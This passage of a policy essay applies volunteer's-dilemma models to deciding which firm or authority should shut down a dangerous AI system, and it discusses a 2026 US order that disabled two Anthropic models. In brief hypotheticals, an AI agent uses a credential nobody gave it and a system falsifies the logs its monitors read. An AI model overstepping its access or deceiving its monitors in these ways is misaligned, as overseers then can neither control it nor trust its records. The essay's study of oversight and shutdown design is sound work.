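Bostrom and colleagues discuss a deliberately arbitrary rule under which only the tallest person able to act may decide. In their five-person model, this works almost as well as a complicated rule in which everyone allows for the unilateralist's curse. But nothing corrects the tallest person's errors, and few people would accept the rule. A better choice would be the firm that can see most of what the system is doing and stop it with the least disruption. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to find out where an incident comes from, the least disruptive way to stop it, who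 controls that mechanism and how to reach them. Before an emergency, companies could record who controls each mechanism and how to reach them.

The best evidence from AI is that a designated safety lead improved teams of agents in one of two programming tasks. Aviation has long put one person in charge. Under US rules, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft and may break other flight rules to the extent an emergency requires. This arrangement works for one crew in one cockpit, but an AI incident may involve several companies that have never worked together.

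Relying on one responder fails when nobody can reach it. If that happens 10% of the time, a real danger goes unstopped 19% of the time, and the average loss rises from $1.9 million to $2.7 million. Adding an equally reliable deputy who takes over only when the responder is unreachable lowers the loss to $2.0 million. Letting the deputy also act after the responder has looked and declined would stop more real dangers but also shut down more harmless systems, leaving the average loss about the same. If a mistaken shutdown cost $50 million instead of $20 million, the average loss would be $3.3 million if the deputy could act only when the responder was unreachable, and $4.3 million if the deputy could also act after the responder declined.

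Naming a responder is also not enough if acting requires a large sacrifice, because the responder may refuse. In the experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues, one person in each group had missed out on a $10 bonus, and another could give up some money to help. Among people who were the only possible helper, 21% declined when helping was anonymous and cost $1, and 40% declined when it cost $4.

Asking for volunteers for the role could help find someone willing. In the same experiment, public credit raised the share of people who preferred to do the good deed themselves from 22% to 36% when the deed cost $1, but only from 15% to 19% when it cost $4. However, someone who wants to be the one who acts may be too ready to see a danger.

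*The multiple-volunteers principle* (2025) studies a rule for assigning a task that needs only one person, under which a volunteer gets the task only if several people volunteer. If people care about who does the task, for instance because some would do it better, everyone can expect a better result than from a random draw. Companies could use this rule to choose a responder in advance, but it might take too long during an incident.

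### Dividing the firms into teams

If the firms cannot agree on one responder, they might at least coordinate in small groups. In *Multiple teams and the volunteer's dilemma*, Konrad (2025) studied possible volunteers divided into teams that can coordinate internally but not with one another. When coordinating does not itself reduce the players' payoffs, their combined payoff depends only on the number of teams.

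This is because a team acts like a single player with a larger benefit. Suppose there are twelve identical firms, each with a benefit b of $10 million and a cost c of $2 million. A team of four would gain $40 million from one shutdown that cost it $2 million, so its cost-to-benefit ratio is 0.05 instead of 0.2. If every team tries to maximize its own total payoff, the earlier formula gives the following results.

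| Arrangement | Nobody acts | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve separate firms | 17.3% | $96 million |
| Six teams of two | 6.3% | $108 million |
| Three teams of four | 1.1% | $114 million |
| One team of twelve | 0% | $118 million |

Each additional team costs the firms $2 million. Konrad finds that players prefer to be in larger teams because the members share the burden. But if coordination becomes increasingly difficult as a team grows, teams of roughly equal size are preferable to very large ones.

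Teams should also cause fewer mistaken shutdowns. If twelve firms each misjudge a harmless system 5% of the time and always act on their judgment, at least one will shut it down 46% of the time. With three teams and the same error rate, this falls to 14%, and a team that shared its evidence would probably have a lower error rate than a single firm. For a dangerous agent, a natural team would be the companies that supply its model, its servers and its internet connection. These companies could all misjudge the agent, though, if they relied on the same false logs.

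### Rules that firms could follow without a leader

Firms might also agree on a rule of conduct that each applies alone. *Efficient Ethical Rules for Volunteer's Dilemmas* looks for the best such rule when the cost of acting varies from person to person and each knows only their own. It applies the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance by having people choose a rule before they learn whether acting would cost them a little or a lot.

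If ten firms are certain of a danger that would cost each of them $10 million, and each firm's shutdown cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $6 million, then in equilibrium each firm acts only if its shutdown cost is below $1.2 million. The best common rule raises that threshold to $2.1 million, because each firm weighs its cost against the loss to all ten firms instead of its own loss alone. This cuts the chance that nobody acts from 9.8% to 1.4%.

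Getting firms to obey this rule is difficult, as it is with Diekmann's superrational rule. Most firms with costs below $2.1 million would do better to stay out if they trusted the others to follow it. The rule works only if firms care about one another's losses or face a penalty for breaking it.

When the danger is uncertain, a second rule should set how strong the evidence must be before anyone acts. In an example by Bostrom and colleagues, a lone actor should act whenever it estimates that acting would do more good than harm. In a group of four, each member should act only if its estimate of the net benefit is at least one standard deviation (the typical size of the errors in such estimates) above zero. The two rules are compatible because a larger group should accept greater losses from acting but also require stronger evidence.

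Actors can also learn from one another's inaction. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, considers people who revise their judgment based on what others do. If nine other firms could see the same system and would always act on a danger, their inaction would be nearly conclusive evidence that it was harmless. But they may be free riding. If they behave as in the first row of the hospital table, a firm that has seen signs of danger should lower its estimate of the probability that the system is dangerous only from 67% to 39% when the other nine do nothing, so it would be a mistake to treat their inaction as a vote against a shutdown.

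Another objection to discouraging people from acting alone is historical. Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of US involvement in Vietnam, even though most others with access presumably thought he should not. They concede that it is unclear whether their principle would have made history go better, though people may remember successful rebels more readily than harmful ones. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats that concession as a reason to reject the argument.

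The objection is stronger for exposure than for shutdown. If an employee wrongly reports a danger to a regulator, officials can investigate before anyone loses a service, but a mistaken shutdown interrupts the hospital immediately. So it makes sense to let many people report a danger but only a few stop the system. Publishing secrets is a harder case because nobody can take them back.

### A legal duty to act

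A law could penalize firms that fail to act. In a preliminary paper, *Solving the generalized volunteers' dilemma*, Friehe and Tabbach (2015) compare two kinds of penalty. The first depends on what each actor did and directly offsets part of c. The second falls on everyone if nobody prevents the harm, so it raises b.

Suppose a danger would cost the public $100 million but cost ten firms nothing, and the firms' shutdown costs again range from $0 to $6 million. Without a penalty, none would act. Fining each firm that did not act about $2.1 million, even if another firm did, would lower the chance that none acts to 1.4%. To get the same result by penalizing the outcome, the law would have to fine every firm $100 million if none acted.

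The smaller fine is more practical but requires more information. A regulator would have to know which firms recognized the danger and estimate their costs well enough to set the fine. The larger fine requires only an estimate of the harm, but it might bankrupt the firms. Friehe and Tabbach also find that a penalty for the outcome is unreliable when several volunteers are needed, since everyone may still do nothing, believing that too few others will act.

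Neither penalty assigns the shutdown to a single firm. With the $2.1 million fine, an average of 3.5 firms would shut the system down. US law sometimes avoids this problem by giving the duty to protect people to someone who has a particular relationship with them, such as an innkeeper or a custodian. An AI law could likewise give the duty to the company that runs the system.

Product safety law gives several companies the same duty without letting them wait for one another. Under the US Consumer Product Safety Act, manufacturers, distributors and retailers must immediately report certain dangerous products. A company is exempt only if it actually knows that the regulator already has adequate information, so hoping that another company has reported is no defense. The same rule could apply to reports about AI systems, but it would be riskier for shutdowns, because several companies could cut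 off service to the same hospital before learning what the others had done.

Penalties for inaction can also encourage mistaken shutdowns. With b at $10 million and c at $2 million, a lone responder should act if it thinks the chance of danger is above 20%. If it would also be fined $30 million for a disaster after failing to act, it should act above 5%. In the hospital example, a shutdown benefits the public only when the chance is above 17%, leaving aside the responder's own gains and losses. A responder that had to pay for the public's losses from both mistaken shutdowns and failures to act would also act at about 17%, but few companies could afford that liability.

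### Compensation and immunity

Compensation pays the responder for business it loses, while immunity protects it from lawsuits. Both lower c, so more firms become willing to act, but a firm with nothing to lose from a shutdown may act on very little evidence. If $1.2 million of the responder's $2 million cost came from legal claims, immunity would lower its threshold for acting from 20% to 8%, and full compensation would remove any financial reason to hesitate.

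A good-faith requirement excludes deliberate abuse, such as shutting down a competitor's customer, but not carelessness. The protection could therefore apply only if the firm had reasonable grounds, used the narrowest effective measure and warned those who depended on the system. These conditions would limit both e and the harm from each mistake. They might also slow the firm down if it feared that a court would later disagree.

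If immunity prevents the hospital from suing the responder, the hospital bears the cost of a mistaken shutdown unless the government or an industry fund compensates it. Such a fund could also compensate the responder. If ten firms split the cost of a $2 million shutdown equally, each would pay $200,000, and the responder would have no reason to resent the others for paying less.

In the repeated game studied by Amir and colleagues, firms can sustain equal sharing without a contract by threatening to stop cooperating permanently after a single lapse. This threat would be a poor way to maintain cooperation against a dangerous agent, because carrying it out would hurt the firms themselves and make the public less safe. Signing a contract beforehand is safer than relying on an informal understanding.

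In experiments, people volunteered more when volunteering cost them less, which supports the idea behind compensation. The experiments don't show whether immunity would make an AI company act, or how many more mistaken shutdowns it would cause.

### A fixed order and agreed triggers

A fixed order of responders keeps the same number of firms able to act but gives only one of them the job at any time. As in the earlier game with a known order, each firm has a reason to pass if it expects the next one to act. The duty must therefore fall on the first firm, with a short time limit and a penalty for letting it expire.

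Putting firms in order limits mistaken shutdowns only if a firm's considered decision not to act ends the process. If every firm that sees no danger passes the decision to the next, ten firms with a 5% error rate still have a 40% chance of stopping a harmless system, because the same ten judgments are made one after another. The next firm should take over when the one before it is unreachable or unable to act, or when new evidence appears.

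Agreed triggers leave less to individual judgment. For example, a company might promise to suspend any agent that uses a credential nobody gave it. A good trigger lowers e. It also lowers c, because following an agreed rule is easier to defend than acting on a hunch. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that kill switches depend on companies deciding in advance how they will respond. Feldgoise and colleagues note that refineries and chemical plants already have systems that automatically stop a process when they detect hazardous conditions.

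Combining several signals can reduce both kinds of error. Many nuclear reactors have four independent channels of safety sensors and shut down when any two detect a danger. If each channel had the hospital example's error rates, this rule would miss a real danger 0.4% of the time and cause a mistaken shutdown 1.4% of the time. These figures assume that the channels' errors are independent. That may not be true of an AI system's monitors, because the system might falsify every log they read, whereas a reactor's sensors measure physical quantities such as pressure. Triggers can also miss a danger that nobody foresaw, so a responder still needs the power to act without a trigger.

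People can combine their judgments by voting, which Bostrom and colleagues find works well in their model. If two of three firms had to agree, the average loss in the hospital example would fall to $0.4 million, compared with $1.9 million for a single responder. But if the vote took a day and a real disaster came after two days on average, the loss would be $4.2 million. Voting is therefore better than a single responder only when the danger is slow enough. Requiring everyone to agree would be much worse because any one actor could block the group, which Bostrom and colleagues point out is the curse in reverse. If ten firms each recognized a real danger 90% of the time, at least one would block the shutdown 65% of the time.

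### Should one authority hold the power?

One authority can quickly take an AI model away from everyone, as the US government showed in June 2026. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, describes a Commerce Department letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it disabled both models worldwide.

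The danger was that people might misuse Fable 5, not that the system was out of control. Maldonado (2026) reports in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that the government acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help users find and exploit software flaws. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow, had revealed only a few minor flaws that the government already knew about, and also worked on other companies' public models.

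The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began returning the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). This doesn't settle whether the order was a mistake, because a temporary danger could have justified it. But every customer lost both models for more than two weeks while the facts were in dispute.

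The case for concentrating the power is that a single authority does not have to wait for others, can act when a company's own losses are too small to make the company act, and can coordinate carriers or data centers that must act together. Voters also know whom to hold responsible. Days before the June order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein thinks the order, issued without clear standards and during a separate legal fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon, was presumably not what Amodei had in mind.

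Critics of the order object to how little the government had to show. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an article in Transformer, asks who may use such a switch and on what evidence. The think tank CEPA points out that the US and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, and that the order came within 24 hours of a company's complaint. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* warns against a power the government could use whenever someone finds a vulnerability, since all software has them.

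Others oppose mandatory kill switches altogether. The lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), dismiss the idea as a response to science fiction. Even if they are wrong about that, a switch poses a security risk, because an attacker who gained control of it could disable every hospital that relied on the system.

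Giving one official the decision also makes each mistake larger. If ten hospitals used ten different systems, and each supplier independently had a 5% chance of a mistaken shutdown, all ten hospitals would almost never lose service together. If one official decided for all ten systems and had the same error rate, they would all lose service 5% of the time. The average number of interruptions would be the same, but after the official's mistake no unaffected hospital could take the others' patients.

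Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, also for Lawfare, warn that proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would stop and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by naming the Secretary of Homeland Security, but other authorities may have their own powers. The Commerce Department used export controls in June, and Cirrone (2026), in *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order*, reports that California's governor is pursuing an emergency shutoff. If two authorities could each order a shutdown, and each independently made a mistake 5% of the time, the chance of at least one mistaken order would be almost 10%. Each might also wait for the other to act when the danger was real.

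A time limit would keep most of the speed of a single decision-maker and reduce the harm from mistaken shutdowns. An official could order a shutdown at once, but the order would lapse after, say, three days unless a court or an independent panel confirmed it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, an order stands unless it is overturned. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, the Secretary then has five days to decide, and no reply counts as a refusal. A mistaken order could stand for a week before the company got any answer, and longer if it had to go to court. The risk of automatic expiry is that a dangerous system could resume if the reviewers were slow. That risk might justify a longer limit for a hospital scheduling system with a safe backup, but if there were no backup, even three days could be too long.
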